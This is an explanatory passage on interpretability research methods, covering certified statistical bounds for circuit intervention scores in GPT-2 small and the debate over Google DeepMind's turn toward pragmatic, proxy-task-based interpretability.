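Researchers usually report an intervention score as a single average over a sample of prompts. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, shows how to attach guaranteed error bounds. For a score between 0 and 1, a standard result by the statistician Wassily Hoeffding gives a margin of

√(ln(2/δ) / 2n)

where n is the number of randomly sampled tests and δ is the acceptable chance of error. With δ = 0.05, it takes 738 tests to get within 0.05 of the true average. The guarantee no longer holds if the researcher keeps checking the results and stops when they look good, which is common in practice.

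Asiaee's bounds stay valid however often the researcher checks. The more efficient version is based on betting. For each possible average m, a hypothetical gambler starts with $1 and bets that the true average is not m. If the true average is m, the bets are fair, and the gambler's money has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching $20. The method rules out every m for which the money reaches $20.

Asiaee tested circuits for the indirect object task in GPT-2 small. Restoring 13 heads recovered an average of 97.2% of the logit difference. The betting method needed 102 prompts to certify that the true average was at least 90%, compared with 1,875 for a version based on Hoeffding's result. Restoring only three heads recovered 96.4%, and the method needed 110 prompts to certify them at the same level. Both certificates are sound, but they don't establish that a circuit is complete.

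The result also depends on how the researcher defines the score. Asiaee counts any recovery above 100% as 100%, which would hide the large overshoots that Miller and colleagues found. Asiaee also compared a network that recognises handwritten digits with a simplified version that kept half of one layer's units. The two agreed 99.0% of the time when each unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but only 68.9% of the time when the chance was 50%. Researchers who test many components and report the best also need stricter bounds. To keep the total chance of error at 5% across GPT-2 small's 144 heads, the simplest correction allows about 0.035% for each head.

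### Judging interpretability by its usefulness

Some researchers doubt that finding the true mechanism should be the goal. In December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that it had moved from ambitious reverse-engineering to working directly on problems that matter for making advanced AI go well. The team would measure progress on proxy tasks, which are measurable stand-ins for the real goal. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda presents the change as a way to address safety problems in today's models. Earlier that year, Robert Wiblin had introduced an interview with Nanda by saying that Nanda no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

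On this view, researchers who focus on internal measures can improve their scores for years without making anyone better at controlling or monitoring a model. The benchmark results give this some support. Sparse autoencoders became popular largely because people could interpret their features, but those features were no better than ordinary dimensions at isolating known variables.

A reader commenting on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* objected that people can rarely predict what a major breakthrough will be good for, and that Newton and Darwin could not have planned their work around its eventual uses. Yogesh, in *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, says that researchers should commit either to understanding the machine or to improving the metric. Joshi and colleagues argue that success on a proxy task matters only if it carries over to the real goal, and that this requires ruling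 out explanations that would work on the proxy but fail elsewhere. They cite edits that stop working when someone rewords the prompt, and probes that fail on new kinds of data.

This last objection is the strongest, but it applies only when conditions change. A company that wants to flag harmful requests can measure how often a probe is right without knowing why it works. To predict how well the probe will work on requests unlike those in the test, the company needs either an account of what the probe detects or further tests on such requests. Further tests are often more practical, since Joshi and colleagues describe counterfactual guarantees as exceptionally difficult to obtain.
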